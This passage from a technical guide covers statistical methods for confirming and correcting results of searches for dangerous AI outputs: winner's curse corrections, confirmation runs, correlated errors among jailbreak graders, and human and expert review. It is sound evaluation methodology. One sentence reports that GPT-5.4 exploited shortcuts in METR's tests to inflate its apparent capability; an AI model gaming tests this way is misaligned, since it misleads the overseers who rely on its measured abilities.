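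The argument also holds in the worked search. If the evaluator counts all 400 draws, requires five flags, and corrects for all 1,000 prompts, the chance of any false confirmation is a little under 5%. A prompt with a true rate of 0.5% then has a 7.5% chance of passing both the search and the confirmation, compared with 4.9% when only the fresh runs count and four flags are enough. Most of that gain comes from counting the search draws as well, and the rest comes from accepting a slightly higher chance of error.

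There are still two good reasons to leave out the discovery sample. First, including it inflates the estimated rate, as Palmer and Pe’er (2017) point out in *Statistical correction of the Winner’s Curse explains replication variability*. Second, a search for dangerous outputs often has no clear number of tests to correct for. Geneticists know how many markers they measured, but an evaluator whose software rewrote prompts based on their scores, or who tried three graders before settling on one, usually can't reconstruct the equivalent number. With only fresh samples, the correction has to cover just the 113 candidates, however messy the search was.

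*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* applies the same principle to choosing test configurations. It used about 15 prompts to select the configurations with the highest success rates, then left those prompts out of the reported results.

### How well confirmation works in genetics and drug screening

Palmer and Pe'er also provide the best evidence that this approach works. They collected 1,652 genetic associations from 100 papers, each of which had tested its discoveries on a second sample. Based on the effects in the discovery samples, 91% should have replicated, but only 48% did. Correcting for the winner's curse lowered the prediction to 54%.

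Two problems explained most of the remaining gap. In some papers, the second sample came from people of different ancestry. Others reported the full size of the second sample for every marker, even though data were missing for some markers. In the 39 papers with neither problem, the corrected prediction was 458 replications out of 707, and the actual number was 457. This suggests that many of the failed replications were real but weak effects that the second sample was too small to detect. An evaluator would overstate the sample size in the same way by writing "300 runs" for a prompt when 40 of them timed out.

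In drug screening, the share of initial hits that pass confirmation varies widely. *Machine Learning Assisted Hit Prioritization for High Throughput Screening in Drug Discovery* (Boldini, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) compiles 17 public screens in which between 11% and 91% of the initial hits failed confirmation. The full range is probably wider, because the compilation excluded screens with failure rates below 5% or above 95%. *The Discovery of New Inhibitors of Insulin-Regulated Aminopeptidase* reports that 1,577 of 3,374 compounds (47%) were confirmed. *Chemical genetics approach to restoring p27Kip1 reveals novel compounds with antiproliferative activity* reports that 60 of the 109 most potent compounds (55%) were confirmed, and cites regression towards the mean as a reason why weaker hits often fail.

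These percentages show that a low confirmation rate is normal after a large search and needn't mean that anyone was careless, but they can't be used to predict the rate for a search for dangerous outputs. Boldini and colleagues add that repeating the same test catches random fluctuations but misses compounds that interfere with the measurement, such as those that glow on their own. Similarly, re-running a prompt with the same grader won't catch the error if the grader always misreads that kind of story.

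### Ways to spoil a confirmation run

Stopping at the first flag is probably the easiest mistake to make, because the flag feels like success. But almost any harmless prompt will eventually produce a flag, so an evaluator who keeps re-running until one appears can "confirm" nearly any finding. Stopping there also inflates the estimated flag rate. If a prompt is flagged on 5% of runs and the evaluator stops at the first flag, dividing one by the number of runs gives an average estimate of about 16%.

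Editing the prompt between runs creates a new candidate each time. If the evaluator tried ten wordings of each of the 113 prompts, ran each wording 300 times, and accepted any that got four flags, the chance of a false confirmation would rise from 3% to about 26%. The edited prompt may well be dangerous, but it needs its own fresh samples, and its flags don't confirm the original. A similar problem arose in genetics, where several European studies were said to confirm a link between the gene DTNBP1 and schizophrenia. The studies had found different risk variants, so it was hard to tell whether any of them had replicated another. The working group held that a new association at a different marker doesn't count as a replication unless researchers can show that both markers reflect the same underlying effect.

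As the earlier sections showed, the highest scores often don't come from the most dangerous prompts. Re-running only the ten worst-looking outputs would leave at least half of the 20 dangerous prompts untested and provide no reliable information about the rest of the list. If there is money to re-run only 30 candidates, a random 30 would include about five of the dangerous ones, and the share confirmed would give a fair estimate for all 113. Evaluators can add prompts they have a particular reason to worry about, as long as the report keeps these separate from the random sample.

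A strong first result can also lead researchers to keep a candidate that failed its retest. Miljkovic, Lozano and colleagues (2023), in *Novel inhibitors that target bacterial virulence identified via HTS*, screened 1.65 million compounds for activity against the bacterium *Shigella* and retested 20,721 hits twice each. Of these, 1,482 worked both times and 763 worked once, about 11% in all. The researchers then added 967 compounds that counted as active only in the original screen, because their first results had been so strong. Those compounds made up 30% of the 3,212 that "passed the confirmation screening". This was defensible in drug discovery, because the next step was another laboratory test and missing a drug could be worse than wasting a test. An evaluator who did the same would report the search's luckiest outputs as confirmed findings.

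## Checking the grader with independent judgement

A confirmation run weeds out candidates that the grader flagged by chance, but not harmless prompts whose outputs it keeps misreading.

Suppose that ten of the 93 harmless candidates in the worked search are decoys of this kind, and that the grader wrongly flags 30% of their outputs. In 300 fresh runs, each decoy gets about 90 flags, while a prompt with a true rate of 5% gets about 15. The pass rule requires only four, so all ten decoys pass, and they would still pass after 2,000 or 20,000 runs. The confirmed list has 20 dangerous prompts and ten decoys, with the decoys at the top. A report based on it would give each decoy a rate of about 30%, with a margin of error of only 5 percentage points.

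The confirmation run makes these mistakes easier to find. About 98% of the flagged outputs from a dangerous prompt are truly dangerous, compared with none from a decoy. Someone who reads three flagged outputs from each of the 30 confirmed prompts, or 90 in all, should be able to tell the dangerous prompts from the decoys, unless they misread the same texts the grader did.

### What a second judgement is worth

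Suppose a shortlist has one real find for every 100 false ones. A second grader that passes 90% of the real finds and 1% of the false ones leaves 0.9 real finds for every false one, so about half of what remains is real. If the second grader instead shares the first one's blind spots and passes half of the false finds, it leaves 0.9 real finds and 50 false ones. Fewer than 2% of the remaining finds are then real, which is hardly better than the 1% before the check.

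The general rule is

odds after = odds before × s₂ / f₂

where s₂ is the share of real finds that the second grader passes and f₂ is the share of the first grader's false finds that it passes. The second grader's ordinary false positive rate can be a very poor guide to f₂, because outputs that fool the first grader are too rare in ordinary text to affect it much.

Researchers measure shared mistakes by error correlation, which is 0 when two graders err independently and 1 when they always err together. If each grader wrongly flags a share f of harmless outputs and their errors have correlation ρ, then the second grader wrongly flags a share f₂ = f + ρ(1 − f) of the harmless outputs that the first one flagged. The table shows the result when f is 1% and the second grader catches 90% of the real finds.

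| Error correlation | False finds that pass | False finds left for each real one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 0.07 | 8% | 9 |
| 0.21 | 22% | 24 |
| 0.56 | 56% | 63 |

The last three correlations come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which had language models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were right 91% to 93% of the time, it was 0.56. Pairs of one leading model and one small one had the lowest correlation, 0.07. Choosing the better of two answers is a different task from spotting danger, so the table is only illustrative, but even a grader with a correlation of 0.07 lets through eight times as many false finds as an independent one would.

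On answer pairs from a safety dataset, the same three leading models were right only 71% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. When one of them was wrong, another was wrong about 70% of the time.

Using another company's model as the second grader may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found higher correlations between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. An evaluator should avoid a second grader from the same family, but shouldn't assume that another company's model is independent.

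Small models' mistakes are more independent than those of leading models, but also more frequent. Adding five small judges to six leading ones roughly doubled the panel's independent information, yet the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

A large panel has the same problem. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, and never more than 1/ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the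 time, compared with the 99.99% expected if the judges were independent. Some of those errors are arguable, because a third of the items were ones that people had disagreed about most. But Schwinn and colleagues also found that graders of harmful outputs could be nearly unanimous and wrong.

A different kind of grader is more likely to provide an independent check, but it may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", a cheaper type of automated judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. This may be partly due to the scoring instructions or the human labels, since unstated conventions would lead every judge to make mistakes on the same items.

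### Graders compared on the same outputs

The cleanest way to compare graders is to have them judge the same outputs. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) did this with 596 outputs that three people had each labelled. One grader was a classifier trained for the job, from the HarmBench benchmark, and the other three were small language models given short instructions. By the paper's counts, people judged about 45% of the outputs harmful.

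| Grader | Precision per output | Sensitivity | Share of outputs flagged | Share flagged × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% | 3% |

The last two columns follow from the others. Gao recommends multiplying a reported rate by the grader's precision, which works well for the classifier. It doesn't correct the language models' rates, because their main fault was missing harmful outputs. Those models were small and compressed, and their instructions were untuned, so their low sensitivities are a poor guide to how a current leading model would perform. They do show that high precision is no evidence that a grader finds most of the harmful outputs.

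The counts also imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of harmless outputs, so its precision would fall from 84% to about 0.6% in a search where one output in a thousand is dangerous.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight graders to 1,040 answers, one from each of two models to each of 520 harmful requests. The graders were a search for refusal phrases, three classifiers and GPT-4o with four different sets of instructions. One researcher labelled every answer and counted 48 as harmful. All eight graders classed 918 answers as not harmful and 10 as harmful. They split on the other 112, which contained 39 of the researcher's 48. A team with little reading time could start with the outputs on which its graders split, then read a random sample of the unanimous ones to look for shared mistakes.

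The HarmBench classifier appears in both studies, and its error rates were completely different.

| HarmBench classifier | Gao's 596 outputs | Wan and colleagues' 1,040 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 97% | 56% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 0.6% |
| Precision per output | 84% | 82% |

Precision was almost the same, so an evaluator who checked only precision would have thought the grader was stable. Some of the change reflects a different definition of harm. For one of the two models, 14 of the classifier's 16 misses were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews, and people can reasonably disagree about when a fake review is harmful. The labels in the second study also came from a single person.

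These differences could reverse a conclusion. OpenAI's moderation classifier made Llama 3 look more vulnerable than Llama 2 (7.7% against 3.5%), while the HarmBench classifier made it look less vulnerable (1.9% against 4.4%). The human labels showed little difference between the two models. The threshold for success also affected the results. With one set of GPT-4o scores from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted and 1.3% when only 5s did.

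In *When Scanners Lie* (2026), Erez, Hofman and colleagues studied Garak, an open-source tool that tests models for many kinds of weakness. They regraded the same outputs using a language model in place of Garak's built-in graders, most of which match fixed patterns of words. In 22 of 25 test categories, the two graders disagreed on more than 5% of outputs, and in six they disagreed on more than half.

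They then had another language model judge the 22 categories. Measured against its verdicts, the built-in graders were right 72% of the time and the replacement 89%, although the built-in graders did better in four categories. Erez and colleagues call this third model independent because it hadn't seen the earlier verdicts. It therefore couldn't copy them, but it could still make the same mistakes as the replacement, which is also a language model, and that would inflate the 89%. A check against one person's labels on 200 outputs found 93% agreement, which is somewhat reassuring. The built-in graders were probably less accurate, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

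### Setting up the human check

A person with the right training is usually the best available second judge, because people and language models have less in common than two language models do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which human review greatly changed a result. The evaluation group METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and removing those successes cut the estimate to about 6 hours. OpenAI advises evaluators to review samples for such problems in every assessment.

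The reviewers should see the output and the conversation it came from, but not the grader's score or the number of flags the prompt received. If they know that every item was flagged, they will tend to judge the items dangerous. Mixing in control outputs that the organisers already know to be dangerous or harmless helps prevent this and lets the organisers measure the reviewers' error rates.

Harmless controls have to be difficult to judge. Plain refusals would only show that reviewers can recognise a refusal, so the best controls are harmless outputs that fooled the grader in an earlier search. If reviewers make no mistakes on 60 such controls, the rule of three puts the upper limit on their false-positive rate, f₂, at about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 controls, again with no mistakes. Dangerous controls show whether a reviewer has grown tired or sceptical and is rejecting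 everything.

A weak judge can still have a high agreement rate if few of the items are dangerous. For *BIABench* (2026), a test of AI agents that analyse microscope images, a cell biologist checked an AI judge's work without seeing its decisions. The two agreed on 97% of the 221 most critical items. But only eight of those items were failures, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with the biologist 96% of the time. The AI judge caught four of the eight failures.

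The biologist could also mark an item as undecidable, and did so for 15% of all items. Reviewers of dangerous outputs need this option too, because a forced guess outside their expertise adds noise that can be mistaken for evidence. Wan and colleagues note that someone with programming experience can judge whether code would work, but may accept a false claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible.

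Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* similarly advises evaluators who use AI graders to compare the grader with expert labels, report the agreement and read some transcripts by hand. It also warns against having a model grade "itself or its relatives". This is hard to avoid at scale. Anthropic itself used Claude to review Claude transcripts when it searched for cybersecurity incidents.

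### Testing the content itself

The most independent check is to test the output itself instead of relying on opinions about the text. If the output is code, someone can run it on an isolated machine. If it is a procedure, a specialist can check whether the steps are correct and in a workable order.

Graders often fail to tell a correct answer from one that is wrong but plausible. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) collected 154 answers in which models, instead of refusing, gave a harmful-looking answer with deliberate errors. Five existing grading methods accepted between 57% and 96% of them. Letting a language-model judge search the web made almost no difference to how many it accepted (57.8% without search and 57.1% with it). They also put the steps of 137 ordinary how-to guides in an impossible order. StrongREJECT, the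 grader that Schwinn and colleagues used to select their outputs, changed its verdict on only 1.5% of the guides it had accepted in the right order.

Their own method splits an answer into steps, checks each step against web sources and then checks the order of the steps. On three of four public benchmarks, it rejected between 22% and 51% of a sample of answers that earlier graders had counted as successes. Every stage still relies on a language model, and the method accepted 42% of the 154 deliberately wrong answers. Nobody verified that each of those answers was wrong, so 42% may overstate its error rate. The method is useful for deciding which answers a specialist should read, but it can't replace the specialist.

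Whether correctness matters depends on the harm. Nguyen and colleagues point out that help with a harmful activity may need to be correct and usable, while for harassment the text itself may be enough. Even a wrong answer to a request for help making a weapon shows that the model didn't refuse. Before asking anyone to check a finding, an evaluator should decide whether it is meant to show that the output is correct and usable, that the text itself is harmful, or only that the model didn't refuse.

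Nobody can responsibly test a procedure for making chemical or biological weapons by following it, so specialists have to judge it on paper in a secure setting. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* describes more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts, who used a purpose-built secure interface to the model. It concludes that such work needs trusted outside partners and strong information security.

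Secrecy makes the verdict hard for others to check. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, offers a reasonable compromise. Developers may leave sensitive details out of a public report if they state that they gave those details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and if that party vouches for the relevant point.

### Correcting a flag rate for known errors

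If an evaluator knows a grader's error rates, a short formula recovers the true share of dangerous outputs from the share flagged. Let q be the share flagged, s the sensitivity, f the false positive rate and θ the true share. The flags come from dangerous outputs that the grader caught and harmless ones that it misjudged, so

q = sθ + f(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (q − f) / (s − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this estimator to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. In the worked search, q is 0.2%, s is 100% and f is 0.1%, so the estimator gives the correct θ of 0.1%.

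When danger is rare, a small error in f can change the formula's estimate a lot. If the evaluator had measured f as 0.15% instead of 0.1%, the estimate would have fallen by half, to 0.05%. To measure f to within 0.02 percentage points, people would have to label about 96,000 harmless outputs. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used an AI model to find pregnant women in police reports of car crashes, calls the corrected count "meaningless" at a prevalence near one in a thousand unless the grader is almost perfect. It therefore applied the correction only to reports that a first search had picked out, where true cases were far more common.

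The same approach works for a shortlist, but the error rates have to be measured on the shortlist. Suppose half of 200 flagged outputs are real, and a second grader passes 90% of the real ones and 50% of the false ones, for a total of 140, or 70%. With f at 50%, the formula gives the correct share of real outputs, (0.70 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 50%. If the evaluator instead set f to 1%, the second grader's false-positive rate on ordinary text, the formula would give 78%.

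Error rates measured on ordinary outputs don't apply to the shortlist, because the first grader has already removed the harmless outputs that are easy to recognise. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, address a related problem at Pinterest, where riskier posts may also be harder to label. They measure error rates on posts drawn by the same random method as the posts they are counting. The equivalent for a shortlist is to have people label a random sample of it. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of their assignment, likewise measures its judge's errors on the same group of runs whose results it corrects.

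*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that a weak grader makes the correction unstable, even when the rates come from the right place, because s − f is small. In the shortlist example, measuring f as 40% would give an estimate of 60%, and measuring it as 60% would give 33%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes two other ways the correction can fail. It has no signal to work with if the grader flags nothing, and it is invalid if the flag rate describes outputs while the error rates describe prompts, or the reverse. The same mismatch must be avoided when correcting by precision.

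The formula also can't correct the rate for a single decoy. If the grader flags 30% of the decoy's outputs and the average f is 0.1%, the formula puts the decoy's true rate at 29.9%, so somebody still has to read the outputs.

### When experts disagree

All of these checks treat the human verdict as the truth, but experts don't always agree on one. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists with similar training use the same scoring guide to rate 360 AI answers to people describing mental health problems. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 depending on what they were rating. Researchers usually treat 0.40 as the minimum. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could lead to a death.

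Some raters were consistently harsher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each explained a coherent approach, so little of the disagreement was carelessness. One put safety first, for example, while another cared more about keeping the person engaged. Averaging their scores may produce a score that none of them would give, and adding more psychiatrists would only measure the average opinion more precisely.

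Agreement can be much higher. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports agreement of about 0.80, on a similar scale, among people who rated how harmful outputs were. But that test included plain refusals, and a shortlist has few of those. Dobi and colleagues report that their AI labeller's false positives were typically borderline when specialists reviewed them. Reviewers of a shortlist should therefore expect more close calls than the raters in that test had.

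It helps to ask experts about facts and judgements separately, because two chemists should usually agree on whether a step would work even if they disagree about whether explaining it is acceptable. If the experts still disagree, the evaluator should report each expert's verdict and apply a rule chosen before the review. Requiring all three experts to call an output dangerous will miss some real finds, while requiring only one will let the strictest expert decide every case.

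## Correcting an inflated score when re-runs are few or impossible

Sometimes evaluators can re-run the flagged prompts only a few times or not at all, for example because the developer has withdrawn the model or refused access, or because each run takes an agent hours. They can still re-grade the stored outputs, but they can't tell from this how often a prompt produces dangerous text, and the flag rate from the search tends to overstate that frequency.

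In the worked search, 20 prompts each have a true rate of 5%. In nearly half of such searches, at least one of them gets 10 or more flags in its 100 outputs. An evaluator who reported that prompt's flag rate without correcting it would give a figure of at least 10%, twice the true rate. Several statistical methods can correct such a figure, but most need records of the whole search, not just the shortlist.

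### Splitting the stored outputs

The simplest correction is to choose prompts using half of each prompt's outputs and measure them using the other half. If the evaluator ranks the 1,000 prompts by their first 50 outputs, the top prompt averages nearly 6 flags in those outputs, a rate of about 12%. Its other 50 outputs had no influence on the choice, and their flag rate averages about 5%, which matches the prompt's true rate.

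The evaluator has to pick the leader using the first half alone. If the evaluator picks it using all 100 outputs and then splits them, the leader's 10 flags will fall about five to each half, and both halves will have a rate of about 10%. Splitting also fails if the search saved only the flagged outputs, or if software kept a prompt because of the same scores the evaluator wants to split.

Even a proper split has a drawback, because each half is a smaller sample. A prompt with a true rate of 0.5% yields at least one dangerous output only 22% of the time in 50 draws, compared with 39% of the time in 100 draws. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, found a similar problem in simulations based on a US job-training trial at 13 sites. Choosing the best site from half of the data instead of all of it lowered the average true benefit at the chosen site by more than a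 quarter.

Cross-fitting recovers some of the loss by swapping the halves and averaging the two results. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared it with other corrections for experiments that pick the best of several treatments. Cross-fitting had the least bias when the treatments were about equally good. The uncorrected estimate did best when one treatment was clearly better, because a clear leader would usually have won without luck and its score needs little correction.

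### Shrinking towards the pool average

Shrinkage pulls each score towards the average for the search, and pulls harder when more of the variation is noise. Empirical Bayes methods estimate how hard to pull from the scores themselves. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), by the statistician Bradley Efron, examines a simple version that dates from 1956. If the noise is normally distributed with variance σ², then

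expected true value = x + σ² × (slope of log p at x)

where x is the observed score and p(x) is the density of observed scores around x. The evaluator doesn't need to know how the true values are distributed. Suppose a search has an average score of 10, and both the true values and the noise have a standard deviation of 10. Around a score of 36, the density falls by about 12% for each extra point, which is a slope of −0.13. The correction is 100 × −0.13, or −13 points, so the estimate is 23.

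The formula's weakness is that it needs the slope at the top of the range, where there are the fewest scores to estimate it from. Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023) note in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* that other methods can therefore do better on the largest effects in genetic studies.

An evaluator can avoid estimating the slope by assuming that the true values follow a bell curve, but the correction can be badly wrong if they don't. In the heavy-tailed search described earlier, one prompt in 500 reliably scores 60 points above the rest. If the ordinary spread of 10 points is all noise, bell-curve shrinkage would cut that prompt's real 60-point lead to about 4. Andrews and colleagues tested this assumption on estimates of how well children from different US neighbourhoods do as adults. Depending on the area, the resulting intervals contained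 the true value between 1% and a little over 80% of the time.

Shrinkage also requires an estimate of the noise. Re-grading stored outputs measures the noise from grading, but measuring the random variation between outputs from the same prompt takes at least two outputs per prompt. Two are enough if the pool of prompts is large, because the covariance between the first and second scores across all prompts estimates how much the prompts vary. Anthropic's audits, with two sessions per scenario, would allow this calculation.

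If most of the pool is mild copyright requests, shrinkage will pull a weapons prompt's score towards their average, so it is safer to shrink within one kind of harm at a time.

### Estimating from the threshold alone

An evaluator who has only the shortlist can still use the fact that every score on it passed the threshold. The conditional method looks for the true value μ that makes the observed score most likely, given that scores below the threshold t would never have reached the list. With noise of standard deviation σ, it maximises

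φ((x − μ)/σ) / Φ((μ − t)/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. The denominator is the chance that a prompt with true value μ passes the threshold at all.

The table uses a threshold of 30 and noise with a standard deviation of 10. The last column gives the shrinkage estimate from the previous example.

| Observed score | Conditional estimate | 95% interval for the conditional method | Shrinkage estimate |
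|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | −16 | −153 to 47 | 21 |
| 36 | 23 | −27 to 55 | 23 |
| 40 | 35 | 1 to 59 | 25 |
| 50 | 49 | 26 to 70 | 30 |

Raising the observed score from 32 to 36 raises the conditional estimate by 39 points. The estimate for a score of 32 is −16, which isn't a possible value if the grader's scale starts at zero. The estimate is so sensitive because prompts with true values far below the threshold produce similar scores when they pass it. Passing scores average about 33 for a prompt with a true value of 0 and 32 for one at −16. A score just above the threshold is therefore evidence that the true value is low, but only weak evidence of how low.

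In genetics, researchers usually select effects that are large in either direction, which keeps the corrected estimate from passing zero. A search for danger selects only high scores, so its corrected estimate can pass zero. Even with selection in both directions, Forde and colleagues found that the widely used conditional methods tended to perform poorly in simulations and on real data for body mass index, height and type 2 diabetes.

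The conditional method also barely corrects scores far above the threshold. It lowers a score of 50 by less than one point, whether that was the only score in the search or the highest of 100,000. The same happens with a yes-or-no grader. If a prompt needs at least one flag in 100 outputs to make the list, the method estimates a rate of 0% for a prompt with one flag, 1.6% for two and 10% for ten.

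### Intervals that are valid for the winner

An evaluator can leave the estimate uncorrected and widen the interval around it to allow for the selection. One way is to make the intervals wide enough that they probably all contain the true scores, which covers the winner whichever prompt it is. With 1,000 independent prompts and noise of 10 points, each interval must extend about 41 points on either side of the score instead of the usual 20.

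For flag counts, the evaluator can calculate a lower limit on the flag rate with the binomial formula and a Bonferroni correction for every prompt in the search. With 10 flags in 100 outputs, the ordinary 95% lower limit is 5.5%, which is above the leading prompt's actual flag rate of 5.1%. Correcting for all 1,000 prompts lowers the limit to 2.1%. The evaluator can then defend the modest claim that the rate is at least 2%, using only the flag count, the number of outputs and the number of prompts. If the search rewrote its prompts as it went, there is no clear number of prompts to correct for.

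Andrews and colleagues developed narrower intervals. Their conditional interval takes into account that the winner's score had to beat the runner-up's, so it is very wide when the two scores are close. Their hybrid method first draws an interval wide enough for all the candidates, then applies the conditional calculation within it. In the neighbourhood data, the uncorrected intervals averaged 1.1 percentile points of adult income, the hybrid ones 3.6 and the conditional ones 21.5. Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid as the default. Its guarantee holds on average over whichever option wins, not separately for each possible winner.

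*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that the hybrid method relies on normally distributed estimates whose variances and correlations are known or can be estimated. An average over many outputs may meet this condition, but a single score from 1 to 10 or a count of two flags does not. In simulations, *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) found that hybrid intervals were narrower on average than a rival method's in every setting, while Berman and colleagues found them wider than necessary. A newer method, from *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), gives narrower intervals than existing approaches by adding some randomness to the choice of winners, so the evaluator has to plan for it before choosing them.

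These methods can also show when luck alone doesn't explain why a later result is lower. In the job-training trial, one site raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, but when researchers tried to copy its programme at 12 other sites, they found an average loss of $1,135. The original site was so far ahead of the others in the trial that the conditional and hybrid corrections changed its estimate by at most $3, and the corrected forecasts for the new sites excluded that loss. Something else must have differed, such as the original site's close ties with local employers. An evaluator could use the same kind of forecast when a developer reports that a later version of a model scores much lower on a flagged prompt. If the new score is below the forecast range, luck in the original search probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

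These corrections all estimate the value of the prompt that won, which usually isn't the most dangerous prompt in the pool. An evaluator who reports the corrected figure as the worst the model can do would therefore understate the danger.

### Corrections in a loop that reuses its test questions

Hu and Tang tested several of these ideas on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, a model wrote four new versions of an instruction. The software scored them on a fixed set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. The researchers then measured the final instruction's accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. In the main study, the selection score exceeded the accuracy on those 600 questions by 13 to 20 points when selection used 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256.

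Some of the reported gains were not real. When a newer model started from a competent instruction and used 16 questions, it appeared to gain 12.5 points on one task and 14.1 on another, but its held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first and didn't change on the second.

They also compared ways to estimate the gain, using 151 runs with 16 selection questions.

| Estimate of the gain | Average bias (points) | Typical error of one estimate (points) |
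|---|---|---|
| Selection score | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Shrinkage, with no new questions | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 unused questions | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 32 unused questions | −0.1 | 7.7 |
| 64 unused questions | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 unused questions | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Testing on 16 unused questions did as well as shrinkage, and testing on 32 did better. Even with 64, the typical (root-mean-square) error of a single estimate was about 6 points, nearly as much as the average true gain of 6.2. Shrinkage removed most of the bias on average, but its error in individual settings still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. It compares candidates with one another, so it can't detect an error that all of them share.

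Hu and Tang also tried a rule that chose the best candidate on half of the questions and kept it only if it beat the current version on the other half. Over whole runs, this rule ended 1.6 points below keeping the best scorer, a difference that could be chance. Each half had only eight questions, and the loop reused the same halves in every round, so the second half soon stopped being an independent check. The result is therefore not evidence against a confirmation run that draws new samples.

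The general pattern should carry over to searches for dangerous outputs. Smaller samples inflate the winner's score more, reusing samples lets the inflation build up, and scoring the winner on a few unused samples removes the bias but leaves the estimate very noisy. A search that keeps rewriting its highest-scoring prompts is much the same loop.

The effect sizes won't carry over to a search for dangerous outputs. Hu and Tang's loops chose among four candidates at a time and scored one answer per question, while a danger search may choose among thousands of outputs that vary from run to run. Their questions also had known answers, so new questions gave an unbiased measure of accuracy. Fresh outputs from a flagged prompt still need a grader, whose mistakes will affect their scores. Finally, dangerous outputs are usually rare, while correct answers are common. If a prompt produces a harmful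 output 1% of the time, 64 fresh runs will all be harmless more than half the time.

### Reporting a result after an adaptive search

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure called SIREN for the same kind of problem. After a search for good prompts ends, the evaluator freezes the shortlist and takes a set of test questions that the search never used. The evaluator then splits these questions in half at random, ten times over. Each time, scores on one half determine each prompt's weight, with higher scores earning more weight, and scores on the other half are averaged using those weights. The final estimate is the average over the ten splits, with an interval calculated by resampling.

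The guarantees treat the finished search and its shortlist as fixed. They also require the weights to change smoothly with the scores, because picking a single winner makes the result jump when two prompts are nearly tied. In simulations of near-ties, 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time with a single winner, and 93.7% to 96.0% of the time with smooth weights.

The researchers tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with 11 open-weight models. The winner's score exceeded their reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's estimates stayed within 0.2 points. This comparison favours SIREN because the reference is the score its own weighting rule would achieve. With the setting they used, that rule gives the winner only slightly more weight than the other prompts. Two prompts with accuracies of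 30% and 40% get weights of 47.5% and 52.5%, so the reference is close to a plain average of the shortlist.

When the researchers compared each method with its own target on new data, the winner's score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN's estimate by 0.24. The winner's curse was probably small here because the shortlists had at most ten prompts and the researchers compared them on more than 1,000 questions.

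An average over the shortlist is usually the wrong measure of danger, because one very dangerous prompt matters more than nine mild ones. SIREN also needs new outputs from every prompt on the list, so it can't be used once the model is unavailable unless someone set outputs aside beforehand. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues leave fully open-ended search, in which software keeps inventing new prompts, to future work.

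One of their simulations is directly relevant to comparing models, though. It compared two equally good systems, one that tried 50 prompts and one that tried 3. When each was judged by its best score on the same questions, the system that tried 50 looked better 94% of the time. Similarly, if evaluators search one of two equally dangerous models harder, that model will tend to look more dangerous.

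### What can stand in for fresh samples

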